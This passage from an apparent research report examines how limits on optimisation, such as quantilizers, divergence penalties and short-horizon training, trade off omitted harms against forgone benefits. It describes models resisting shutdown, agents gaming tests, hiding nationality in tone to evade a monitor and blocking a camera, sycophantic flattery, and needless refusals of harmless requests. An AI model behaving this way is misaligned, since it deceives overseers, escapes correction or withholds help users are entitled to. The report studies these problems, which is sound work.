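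Thorstad considers the tax high. Ignoring the small discount for time, the ordinary agent collects 3 per run and the indifferent agent averages 2.5. If the coin in the long run were worth 30, the figures would be 30 and 16, and the gap grows without limit as that coin's value rises. Thornley and colleagues measured how much extra training the agents needed and what share of the coins available in a run of the chosen length they collected. Thorstad instead counts all the coins the agents could have collected, whatever the length, which is the relevant comparison for forgone benefits.

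Thornley and colleagues chose their measure because an agent rewarded for total coins would learn to prefer longer runs and might resist shutdown. They expect a deployed agent to face choices between actions with uncertain results, rather than to choose at random whether to allow shutdown. In those choices, they expect it to be unwilling to give up anything to change how long it runs, though they acknowledge that this step in the argument is somewhat speculative.

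Even that form of indifference has a drawback. Suppose the agent that manages a town's water could buy a battery whose only effect is to keep the agent running through a storm. A fully indifferent agent would not buy it, although without it the town might lose both the water savings that U counts and the clean water that U omits. The operators could buy the battery themselves, but only if they foresaw the need.

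In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models. With two training algorithms, their grid-world agents scored 11% and 18% higher than ordinary agents on the measure of coins collected for the chosen length. They then put language models in a situation unlike their training, where the models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. The average probability of doing so fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from more than half to 1% or less. This is progress, but operators cannot count on stopping a model that still interferes with probability 0.23 or more.

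Current models usually stop when asked. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted verifiable shutdown requests into three sets of recorded tasks. Seven models failed to comply between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time, depending on the set, and none complied in every scenario.

### Why shutdown suits harms better than forgone benefits

Suppose the agent earns 3 a month in measured utility. In one case, it also causes 5 a month of harm that its utility function omits. In the other, it causes no harm but fails to provide a benefit of 5 a month that it could provide without lowering its measured utility. The table gives the monthly true utility for each action the operators might take.

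| State of the agent | V with an omitted harm of 5 | V with a forgone benefit of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Running with the old utility function | −2 | 3 |
| Shut down | 0 | 0 |
| Running after a successful revision | 3 | 8 |

In the first case, shutdown helps even before anyone has worked out what went wrong. In the second, it gives up the measured utility without creating any of the missing benefit. If the revision takes two months, shutting the agent down in the meantime gains 4 in the first case and loses 6 in the second. Operators who find a missing benefit should therefore leave the agent running while they work on the new utility function, unless they also suspect a harm.

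If the operators only suspect the harm, they gain on average by stopping the agent when the probability of harm is above 60%, because the expected harm is then greater than the 3 the agent earns. But a forgone benefit, however probable, can't justify stopping this agent unless it has to be stopped to be revised.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, shutting the agent off leaves the world as it is at that moment, so it doesn't reverse damage that has already happened. If the recommendation system has already reduced diversity and well-being from 7 to 1, they remain at 1 until someone spends resources to rebuild them. An agent with a revised U might do this faster than people could, which is another reason to treat shutdown as a pause.

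### Whether the new utility function captures the benefit

In the original list of ten trades, the 0.1-quantilizer always takes trade 10, which scores 10 and has a true utility of 8. The operators then learn about the pension funds and add a term for the rescue, trade 4. This trade earns 4 in profit, and the rescue is truly worth another 20. If the operators value the rescue at 5, trade 4 scores 9 and the agent still chooses trade 10. If they value it at 7, trade 4 scores 11 and the agent always chooses it, for a true utility of 24.

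This revision recovers the whole loss even if the estimate is only about a third of the true value. But an estimate of a quarter of the true value recovers nothing, and the operators might wrongly conclude that the agent had considered the pension funds and found something better to do. They can check by looking at which actions the agent takes after the revision, not just at whether the new term exists. With q = 0.2, the rescue only needs to be among the top two trades, so a value of 5.5 is enough, but the agent then chooses it only half the time.

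The new term can also leave something out. If the operators reward every panic that the agent halts, a maximiser could raise its score by starting panics and then halting them. A quantilizer would do this at most 1/q times as often as people do. Rewarding the agent for reducing the pension funds' losses, relative to what they would have lost without it, would be better, but that reduction is harder to measure.

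A revision also changes which unnoticed effects the agent produces. Suppose trade 10 had been keeping a small exchange in business, and nobody had recorded this effect. That benefit disappears once the agent switches to the rescue. By correcting a known omission, the operators may have caused a loss they don't know about, so they should review the agent again after each revision.

### Whether the benefit is still available

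Opportunities can last for years or only an hour. If the operators discover a month after a market panic that the agent could have halted it, the pension funds will already have sold. Revising the utility function can then help only in the next panic, so the value of the revision depends on how often such opportunities return.

Suppose a continuing opportunity has a 5% chance of disappearing each month after the review. If the operators have a 20% chance of noticing it at each review, they find it before it disappears in about 83% of cases. If that chance is only 1%, they do so in about 17% of cases. Slow discovery therefore reduces the benefit they can ever recover, on top of what they lose while they wait.

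Revising U may also fail to correct a quantilizer, because the revision changes the ranking of actions but not their base probabilities. A quantilizer will never try a cancer treatment that the researchers behind its base distribution would never try, however highly the revised U scores it.

A small base probability is not much better. If people would take the action one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer takes it at most one time in ten thousand. With one decision a day, the average wait is about 27 years. The limit that protected people from rare harms while U was wrong therefore also delays a rare beneficial action after they have corrected U, whereas a maximiser would take that action once U had been revised enough.

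The operators can lower q, and the agent would take the action half the time if q were 0.000002. But the lower q would apply to every action. If people cause an average of 0.01 in omitted harm per decision, Taylor's bound on the agent's expected harm would rise from 1 to 5,000. The actual harm may be far smaller, but the guarantee would no longer have any practical use.

They can instead revise D by giving the new action a probability of 0.005 and scaling everything else down slightly. With q still at 0.01, the agent can now take it up to half the time. If the action does an unforeseen harm of h, the bound becomes

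(0.995 × 0.01 + 0.005h)/0.01 ≈ 1 + 0.5h

Adding an action to D also weakens the guarantee, but the additional risk comes from that one action, which the operators can test first. Lowering q raises the permitted frequency of every rare action in D, including those that nobody has examined. When the operators know exactly which action they want, revising D is clearly safer. They then have to trust their own tests of that action, because its probability in D no longer reflects what people have done in the past.

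They can do this only for actions somebody has thought of. If no researcher has imagined the best cure, the operators don't know what to add to D.

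## Experiments that limit optimisation of an imperfect reward

Researchers can measure what limited optimisation gives up by building a task whose true reward they know and training agents on a reward that leaves part of it out. Carey tested quantilizers this way in 2019, using three games and recordings of people playing them.

### Quantilizers in three games

In Mountain Car, a car starts in a valley and has to reach a finish line on the hill to its right. The true reward is −1 for each time step, so finishing sooner scores higher. Carey instead rewarded the agents for the car's position at each step, which increases to the right. Crossing the line ends the game, so an agent can earn more of this reward by staying on the hill. A hundred extra steps at an average position of 0.3 would add 30 to the position reward and subtract 100 from the true one.

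Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot. Its true reward grows with how long the run lasts and how far the robot travels, but Carey rewarded the agents only for leaning forward at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the measured reward is the game score. The true reward subtracts a penalty for the time the ball spends trapped between the upper-right bumpers, where a player can keep it bouncing indefinitely by nudging the table.

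The base distributions came from 901 recorded runs of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked whole runs by measured reward, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to copy them. He tried several values of q between 0.5 and 0.01. For comparison, he trained an imitator on all the runs and a reinforcement-learning agent to maximise the measured reward.

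The maximisers earned high measured rewards and low true ones. The car stayed on the hill, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers beat the maximisers on true reward in every game, but they beat the imitator only in Hopper, where the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better and those with a larger q did about as well. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The paper's abstract claims that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which is true of the maximisers but not of the imitator.

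This ranking is not what one would expect from Carey's theorems. Video Pinball is the only one of the three games where a quantilizer has a guarantee, because trapping the ball can only reduce the true reward. Carey suggests that the mismatch may have arisen because the quantilizers learned from a sample of runs instead of the full base distribution, or because the networks copied that sample imperfectly.

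The strictest setting used only 1 per cent of the recordings, which is 38 runs of Hopper, 9 of Mountain Car and about 4 of Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, the measured reward showed no clear trend as q fell, so networks that copied higher-scoring games did not reliably score higher. If a quantilizer doesn't raise the measured reward, it has no gain to offset any losses.

In Hopper, human runs with more forward lean also tended to have a higher true reward. Selecting for lean therefore also selected for distance, which the measured reward left out. The imitator and the milder quantilizers missed some of this distance because they selected too weakly, while the maximiser lost it because it found a way to lean without walking.

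### Limits that keep an agent near a base policy

In 2023 Leo Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in language models. They worked with reward models, which are networks that predict how much people will like an answer. They used a large reward model as the true reward and smaller ones as proxies. As they optimised harder against a proxy, the true reward first rose and then fell. Karwowski and colleagues' early-stopping rule is meant to stop an agent before such a fall.

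Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compared several penalties for moving away from a base policy, a way of acting that the operators already have. They count a measured reward as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward when the agent follows the base policy. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward below that of the base policy. In this report's terms, they compare each agent with an imitator.

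They prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward over the base policy:

(gain in V)/σ_V ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in U)/σ_U − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

The σ terms are the standard deviations of the true and measured rewards under the base policy, and r is the correlation between the two rewards. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the agent has moved from the base policy. It equals the ratio of the agent's probability of each action to the base policy's probability, averaged over the agent's own choices, minus one.

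For a quantilizer that does not split an action at the boundary, χ² equals 1/q − 1, which is 9 when q = 0.1. If measured rewards follow a normal distribution, the top tenth averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between measured and true reward is 0.9, the theorem then guarantees the 0.1-quantilizer a gain of about half a standard deviation in true reward. Below a correlation of about 0.81, it guarantees no gain. The bound covers omitted benefits as well as omitted harms, but operators need to know this correlation to use it.

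Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on five tasks:

- In a traffic simulation, the agent controls some of the cars where a slip road joins a motorway. The measured reward is the average speed of all cars, and the true reward is a short average journey time.
- In a simulated epidemic, the agent sets the level of lockdown. The measured reward leaves out the political cost of some decisions.
- In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, the agent gives insulin. The true reward tracks the patient's health, while the measured reward gives priority to saving money on insulin.
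- A language model answers questions. A small reward model supplies the measured reward and a much larger one the true reward.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes. The measured reward also pays it for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

The researchers penalised the agent for departing from the base policy, either in its choice of action in each situation or in how often it reached each situation. The choice of penalty matters most in the diabetes task. An agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step acts much like the base policy, but the patient's glucose level drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty in a broad class based only on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement over the base policy.

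The table gives the median true reward from five training runs, using the best penalty of each kind at its best strength. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | No limit | Limit on actions | Limit on situations | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
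| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as for actions | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a limit, every agent did much worse than the base policy. In the traffic task, for example, a car stopped on the slip road and blocked everyone behind it, which let the cars on the motorway go faster. With a limit on situations, agents in the traffic and diabetes tasks improved about 85% as much as agents trained on the true reward, even though they never received that reward. A limit can therefore recover most of an omitted value when good behaviour is close to the base policy.

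In the epidemic, the best limit achieved only 21% of that improvement. The base policy copies a mixture of hand-written rules and strategies that governments used, and the agent trained on the true reward did far better than any of them. Removing the limit did not help, because the agent then exploited the missing political cost. The result tables list true rewards but not measured ones, so they do not show how much measured reward each limit gave up.

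### Two penalties on the same language model

For a chatbot that gives single answers, penalising actions is equivalent to penalising situations, so the only choice is between the usual KL penalty and a χ² penalty. The median true reward was 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with χ². Another language model preferred the trained model's answers to the base policy's 51.5% of the time with KL and 52.8% with χ². The rate was between 52% and 54% in all five χ² runs, but one of the five KL runs ended in reward hacking, and its answers were preferred only 12% of the time.

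The KL penalty depends on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities, while the χ² penalty depends on the ratio itself. If training makes an answer a thousand times more likely, the ratio is 1,000 and its logarithm is about 6.9. A χ² penalty therefore does far more to discourage answers that the base policy would almost never give.

In the trading example, an agent with a KL penalty of strength 10 crashes the market 0.8% of the time, and its average true utility is −0.1. Subtracting 5 × χ² from the expected profit instead reduces the crash rate to 0.05%, and the agent still halts the panic 8.5% of the time. Its average profit falls slightly, from 6.7 to 6.3, but its average true utility rises to 7.2.

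In the language-model experiment, the "true" reward was also a network's prediction. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a model on it for comparison, because they found that enough optimisation could hack it too. If both reward models give too little weight to some quality of an answer, such as admitting uncertainty, an agent's answers could lose that quality without any change in the reported results.

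### Setting the limit without seeing the true reward

The table slightly overstates how well the limits work, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the best strength for each penalty. Operators who don't know the true reward have to choose a strength another way. The full results show how the penalties perform when their strength is badly chosen.

In the traffic task, the best χ² penalty on situations and actions gave a true reward of −1.15. A penalty five times as strong gave −1.85, still better than the base policy. A penalty a quarter as strong gave −54.35, almost as bad as no limit at all. For the language model, a χ² penalty ten times too strong lowered true reward by 0.23, while one ten times too weak lowered it by 7.74. Operators of these two systems should therefore choose a stronger penalty than their best guess, giving up a small benefit to avoid a very large harm.

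The diabetes task doesn't fit this advice. A penalty five times too strong lowered the true reward there from about −47.5 to −113.3, well below the base policy's −72.6, while one four times too weak gave −93.3. In theory, a strong enough penalty returns the base policy, so the additional loss probably comes from the training method, which estimates the penalty with a second neural network. In the tomato task, the weakest χ² penalty on situations and actions gave 0.53, compared with 2.35 for no penalty. An imperfectly applied limit can therefore do worse than either the base policy or the agent trained without a limit.

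The theorem gives a suggested strength of σ_U × √(1 − r²), which the operators could calculate if they could estimate the correlation r on ordinary behaviour. The suggested strength is highest, at σ_U, when there is no correlation. That strictest setting produced the −1.85 in the traffic task and the −113.3 in the diabetes task. The formula is a useful starting point, but the operators still need to test the trained agent against a measure it was not trained on.

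### Short horizons with a person's approval

In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested agents that look only one step ahead. Each step's reward included an overseer's approval, which was an estimate of long-term value made without waiting to see what happened. Ordinary reinforcement-learning agents received the same rewards. The only difference was that their training also credited each step with the rewards that came after it.

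In the first task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Its first reward depended on whether the tests were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Its second depended on how many of those tests the code passed. Ordinary training produced very easy tests, such as a set that all had the same correct answer, and code that passed them without solving the problem. The short-horizon model earned a lower measured reward but did better on high-quality tests that it had not written.

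In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made the loan decision from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. For one applicant, it described the same finances more negatively when the researchers changed her nationality from Welsh to English.

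The short-horizon model scored about as high as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions. It gave up as much as 30 percentage points of accuracy in exchange for fairness, which the measured reward left out. The ordinary model scored higher than is possible without using nationality and almost never triggered the monitor, so an operator who looked only at the scores would have chosen the wrong model.

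The third task was a grid world where an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the run when it detects a box in the hole. The designers want one box delivered, but an agent that blocks the camera can deliver two. A one-step agent with accurate approval delivered one box, giving up most of a point of reward. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera.

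The researchers also made the overseer's approval less accurate by adding noise. Agents with very short horizons then failed to deliver even one box. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for good performance but too short for the trick with the camera. The operators have to find that range, which depends on how well the overseer can predict what will be useful.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a short-horizon agent can at least match an expert on measured reward if the overseer scores each action by the total reward the expert would go on to collect after it. The agent then takes the step that would be best if the expert took over afterwards, so it does at least as well as an agent that imitates the expert. The proof covers only measured reward, so the agent may still lose a benefit that the expert provides but the reward leaves out.

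The method does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The method also fails if the approval depends on what happens next. When the researchers based approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the loan model, the agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again.

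Farquhar and colleagues argue that agents trained this way will miss very good strategies that people cannot understand in advance. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo against the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A short-horizon agent would have great difficulty learning it. They did not test this loss, and because the reward in Go is simply winning, the example concerns a benefit that the reward includes. In 2025 they judged that the risks from existing systems were too limited to justify the method's drawbacks, and advised developers to improve their monitoring first.

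### Choosing among sampled answers

Developers can also apply a limit after training, as in best-of-n sampling. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, pushing such a method too far must lower the true reward. It also introduces HedgeTune, which searches for the best setting for such a method. In its experiments, hedged methods did significantly better than ordinary best-of-n with little extra computation.

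*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tests best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With ordinary best-of-n, the share of correct answers rose and then fell as the number of samples increased. The paper's method, caution, trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. If this network predicts the features of an answer badly, the answer is probably unusual, so the method lowers its score before choosing. With caution, accuracy kept improving as the number of samples grew.

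The peak in ordinary best-of-n is therefore not a fixed property of the task. Limiting the number of samples gives up correct answers that a wider search could find, and a limit aimed at unfamiliar answers may recover some of them. The paper criticises an earlier approach as too conservative because it rejected better answers that were only slightly unusual. Caution could have the same flaw, because a correct but original solution is also hard to predict.

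*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that control robots using camera images and written instructions. A separate verifier model scores candidate actions for safety and progress on the task. As the number of candidates grew, best-of-n increasingly selected actions that the verifier had scored too highly.

To reduce this, the researchers kept 75 candidates and tried soft best-of-n, which draws one at random but favours higher scores, with β setting how strongly. A larger β means stronger optimisation here, whereas in a KL penalty it means weaker optimisation. In the usual exponential version, when β is 16, a candidate that scores 0.9 is about five times as likely to be drawn as one that scores 0.8. When β is 0.5, it is only 5% more likely, so the robot's choice is close to a random draw from the base model.

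The researchers ran each of 60 cases ten times and recorded how often the robot finished the task safely and how often it broke a safety constraint. No single value of β was best on both measures for every type of scoring error, and they describe the benefit as modest. Recording both is good practice for any test of a limit, because a robot that never moves breaks no constraints, and only the completion rate shows that it leaves its tasks unfinished.

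### Benefits that full optimisation would have raised

Most of the omissions in these experiments are harms, such as a trapped ball, a blocked slip road, the political cost of a lockdown and a hidden use of nationality. None of the experiments was designed around an omitted benefit that an unlimited agent would have provided and a limited agent would have given up. Distance in Hopper comes closest to an exception, because stronger selection among human runs increased it, but the maximiser still got less true reward than the quantilizers.

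This follows partly from how researchers choose their tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted their training settings mainly so that agents without a limit would hack their rewards. Farquhar and colleagues tried another task, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, but the agents learned the same competitive bidding as the short-horizon agents. The researchers left the task out of their main results.

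Testing a safeguard on tasks where something goes wrong without it makes sense, but such tasks can't show how often a limit would help in ordinary use. They also can't show how much value the limit gives up when full optimisation is harmless, as in the version of the trading example where the eleventh trade hurts nobody.

The experiments also don't separate two causes of loss. In the epidemic experiment, the best limited agent scored 7.59 below the agent trained on the true reward. That gap combines the effects of leaving out the political cost and of staying close to what governments did. Training another agent on the true reward under the same limit would separate them. If it also scored about −10, the limit would explain nearly all of the loss, and adding the political cost to the measured reward would recover very little. A score of about −3 would mean that the missing cost explained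 most of the loss, which could then be recovered by adding that cost without loosening the limit.

Researchers could use the same methods to study benefits that the reward omits. For example, they could train agents to plan bus routes that carry the most passengers, and leave traffic congestion out of the reward. If busier routes relieve more congestion, the unlimited planner should relieve the most, and the experiment would show how much of that benefit each limit loses. However, researchers could only test benefits they already know about, because they have to measure them.

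## Deployed systems and the benefits nobody measured

Unlike experimenters, who decide in advance which value to leave out of a reward, companies that release AI systems leave things out by accident and learn of it later, often from their users. Their accounts are less exact than experiments, but they record how long people took to notice a loss and whether the value came back.

### Flattery and warmth in GPT-4o

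On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) traces this behaviour to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

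OpenAI knew that candour mattered. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has a section against sycophancy, as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025). But no test in the release process measured sycophancy. The standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

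By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. By its own account, then, candour was back to its earlier level about five days after the release began.

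Milder optimisation would probably have reduced the damage. If 1% of the earlier version's answers were sycophantic, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 based on that version would have given sycophantic answers at most 10% of the time, however many thumbs-up they earned. OpenAI went further by restoring the earlier version, which amounts to setting q to 1.

A benefit can go unnoticed for as long as people have it, as later happened with the same model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, and brought it back for paying subscribers after protests (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). Users had told the company that they relied on the old model for creative ideas and preferred its warmth. In its retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) writes that it learned more about how people used GPT-4o after this first withdrawal,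 and that their feedback shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

People disagree about whether the lost value returned. Fortune (2026) reported that about 100,000 people still used GPT-4o daily and that they did not find GPT-5.2 equivalent. The 0.1% figure doesn't settle the matter, because people without a subscription could not choose the old model. OpenAI gave up part of the warmth on purpose when it added safeguards to detect possible health problems and to discourage the kind of relationship that some users had formed with GPT-4o.

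Limiting how far a system can depart from a base distribution preserves the distribution's bad features along with its good ones. A successor that stayed close to GPT-4o would have kept more of that model's warmth, but also more of the people-pleasing style it was known for, and would have gained less from whatever GPT-5 did better.

### The loss of variety

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model, and then turn it into an assistant through post-training on example answers and rewards. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a forum post of November 2022, the researcher known as Janus compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with its base model, davinci. When Janus asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 gave almost the same noncommittal answer every time, while davinci's answers varied widely. Text-davinci-002 also strongly favoured 97 as a "random"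 number between 0 and 100.

Janus raised the temperature, the setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. At 1.4 the answers hardly changed, and at 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense. Users could not restore the lost variety by changing this setting alone.

Janus at first blamed the loss of variety on reinforcement learning from human feedback, then corrected the post after learning that OpenAI had used another method. A later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, explains that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, and that this model lost more variety than one trained by reinforcement learning. Carey built his quantilizers in a similar way, so a learned quantilizer may lose variety too. This is an inference, and the resemblance is loose because an exact quantilizer stays within a cap that a trained network can exceed.

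Scoring answers one at a time cannot protect variety, because variety is a property of a set of answers. If one joke scores slightly higher than all the others, a maximiser gives everyone that joke. An exact quantilizer protects variety better than it protects most omitted benefits, because its cap applies to groups of answers as well as single ones. If no theme accounts for more than 2% of the stories in the base distribution, no theme can exceed 20% under a 0.1-quantilizer, so at least five themes must remain. But if a tenth of the stories already share a theme, the cap allows every story to have it.

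In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the loss of variety in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and compared their meanings. Averaged over 15 tasks, two finished assistants kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly, without first training on example answers, kept 93%.

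Some of the lost variety was worth losing because it consisted of different wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems and 83% remained on a test of following instructions.

Their results for creative writing come closest to showing how much quality is given up to keep variety. The base model produced the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories in 16 attempts, and the assistants about 2.6, but the assistants' stories beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The models trained only by reinforcement learning kept almost all the variety and won about half the time. This suggests that gentler training would have kept the variety but given up much of the improvement in quality, though it isn't a clean test because those models were never rewarded for good stories.

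Imitation alone did not preserve variety. One assistant lost 62% of the base model's variety when it learned to copy answers written by two other models. Further training on answers from a wider range of sources restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trace the problem to before the imitation training. They found that example answers could reveal and amplify sameness but not introduce it, and that prompting alone could produce similar sameness in base models. A quantilizer that used such a model as its base distribution would inherit the sameness.

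Nearly four years after Janus's post, the variety has only partly returned. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. Asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. Their answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data.

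Parikh also scored each model by how surprising its answers were, given the answers of all the others. Each extra bit means the answers were half as likely among the other models. OpenAI's models fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and scores for Google's, xAI's and Alibaba's models also fell. Anthropic's fell to 1.00 with Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest score of all, then rose to 1.98 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The panel as a whole showed no trend after adjusting for model size. One-word answers are easy to compare, but they may not predict how varied a model's essays are.

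Evidence from longer answers is more disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models independently arrive at similar ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that the earlier study's similarity threshold was too low, because 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas also passed it. Pairs of answers from the original study passed two to three times as often as those pairs, so some of the effect remained. However, nobody had collected human answers to the same prompts for comparison.

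Researchers also disagree about how easily developers can restore variety. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) concludes that reliable methods are lacking. Schaeffer and colleagues raised measured variety just by changing the prompt. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), further training moved variety towards a target, including in models that began with too much. Both methods improved results on a measure of variety that somebody had already chosen.

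### Needless refusals

Developers also lose benefits by making a system too cautious. Refusing dangerous requests prevents harm, but when a model refuses a harmless request that looks dangerous, the user loses a useful answer. A developer who scores only the harm avoided will not see this loss.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found that they refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests. These rates were almost uncorrelated with how often the models complied with harmful requests (r = −0.03). The model that refused the most harmless requests still complied with 11.70% of the harmful ones. Many of these refusals therefore seem to have withheld help without making the models safer.

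Models now rarely refuse prompts on the older tests. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), they refused at most 2.8% of prompts on XSTest, an older set of harmless requests with alarming wording, but between 15.2% and 45.2% on the newer FalseReject. Developers may have fixed the errors the old test measured and left similar ones elsewhere, although the new prompts are also harder by design. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that take speech as input, Gemini-2.5 had an average refusal rate of 66.20%. All these tests use prompts designed to look harmful, so the figures greatly overstate how often a typical user meets a needless refusal.

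Operators who want to recover lost answers to harmless prompts need to know which part of the system is blocking them. On one difficult set of such prompts, a separate filter blocked 17.4% before Claude Opus 5 could finish answering, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Revising the model's objective could therefore recover only about a quarter of these lost answers.

In biology, the lost benefits matter and the danger is real. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions that differed only in the protein involved: harmless, borderline or with potential for misuse. Across all versions, the models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the prompts. Grok 4.20 was the best at telling the risky versions from the harmless ones, yet it ranked only seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse than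 its predecessors at making this distinction, and no better at detecting risky requests. The researchers all work for one company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, so independent replication would be useful.

Weidener and colleagues point out that when a model runs a chain of design steps, a single refusal stops the whole chain. If the model needlessly refused 5% of steps at random, a ten-step project would fail about 40% of the time.

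Milder optimisation for harm avoidance would keep some of these answers. Suppose experts refuse 2% of harmless requests and a refusal always gets the best safety score. A system that maximises this score refuses every request. A 0.1-quantilizer based on the experts refuses 20% of the harmless ones, and a system that imitates the experts refuses 2%.

### Why the recorded cases cannot show how common unnoticed losses are

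A refusal is at least visible to the person who receives it. Other losses leave no such trace, and every case on record is one that somebody noticed. If N is the number of omissions and p is the chance that somebody notices and reports one, the expected number of recorded cases is

n = N × p

Ten recorded cases could mean 20 omissions if half of them get recorded, or 1,000 if 1% do. We don't know what share gets recorded, so we can't estimate the total from the number of recorded cases alone.

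It also makes omissions look easier to notice than they are. A company might have 10 conspicuous omissions, each with a 20% chance of being noticed in any month, and 90 obscure ones, each with a 0.1% chance. After a year, it would have noticed about nine of the conspicuous omissions and one of the obscure ones. Somebody who studied only those ten would conclude that omissions are usually noticed within months, although about 90 of the 100 were still hidden.

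The bias is probably worse for forgone benefits than for harms. Users complained about flattery because they could see it in their conversations, and about the loss of warmth because they had enjoyed it. Nobody complains to a company about lacking a benefit that none of its products has ever provided. OpenAI's five-day correction therefore does not show that companies usually correct omissions quickly, and the small number of famous cases does not show that omissions are rare.

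Operators could estimate how many things of value a system's utility function omits. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next, and two teams reviewing an AI system could use a similar method. If one team found 20 omissions and the other 15, with 10 in common, the estimated total would be 20 × 15/10 = 30. The teams would have found 25 between them, so about 5 would remain unfound. But the estimate is too low when some omissions are harder to find than others, because both teams then tend to miss the same ones.

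The operators could also measure p directly for some benefits by secretly removing known benefits from test versions and seeing how often the reviewers notice. The result would only cover the kinds of benefit that somebody thought to remove, and reviewers probably notice those losses more easily than others.

### Three kinds of unmeasured benefit

The benefits that remain unmeasured pose different problems depending on what people know about them and whether anybody already provides them.

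A benefit is *known but unmeasured* when people can name it but have no score for it. Candour was one such benefit at OpenAI until the company added tests for sycophancy. Others, such as the beauty in Neth's example, may never have a satisfactory measure.

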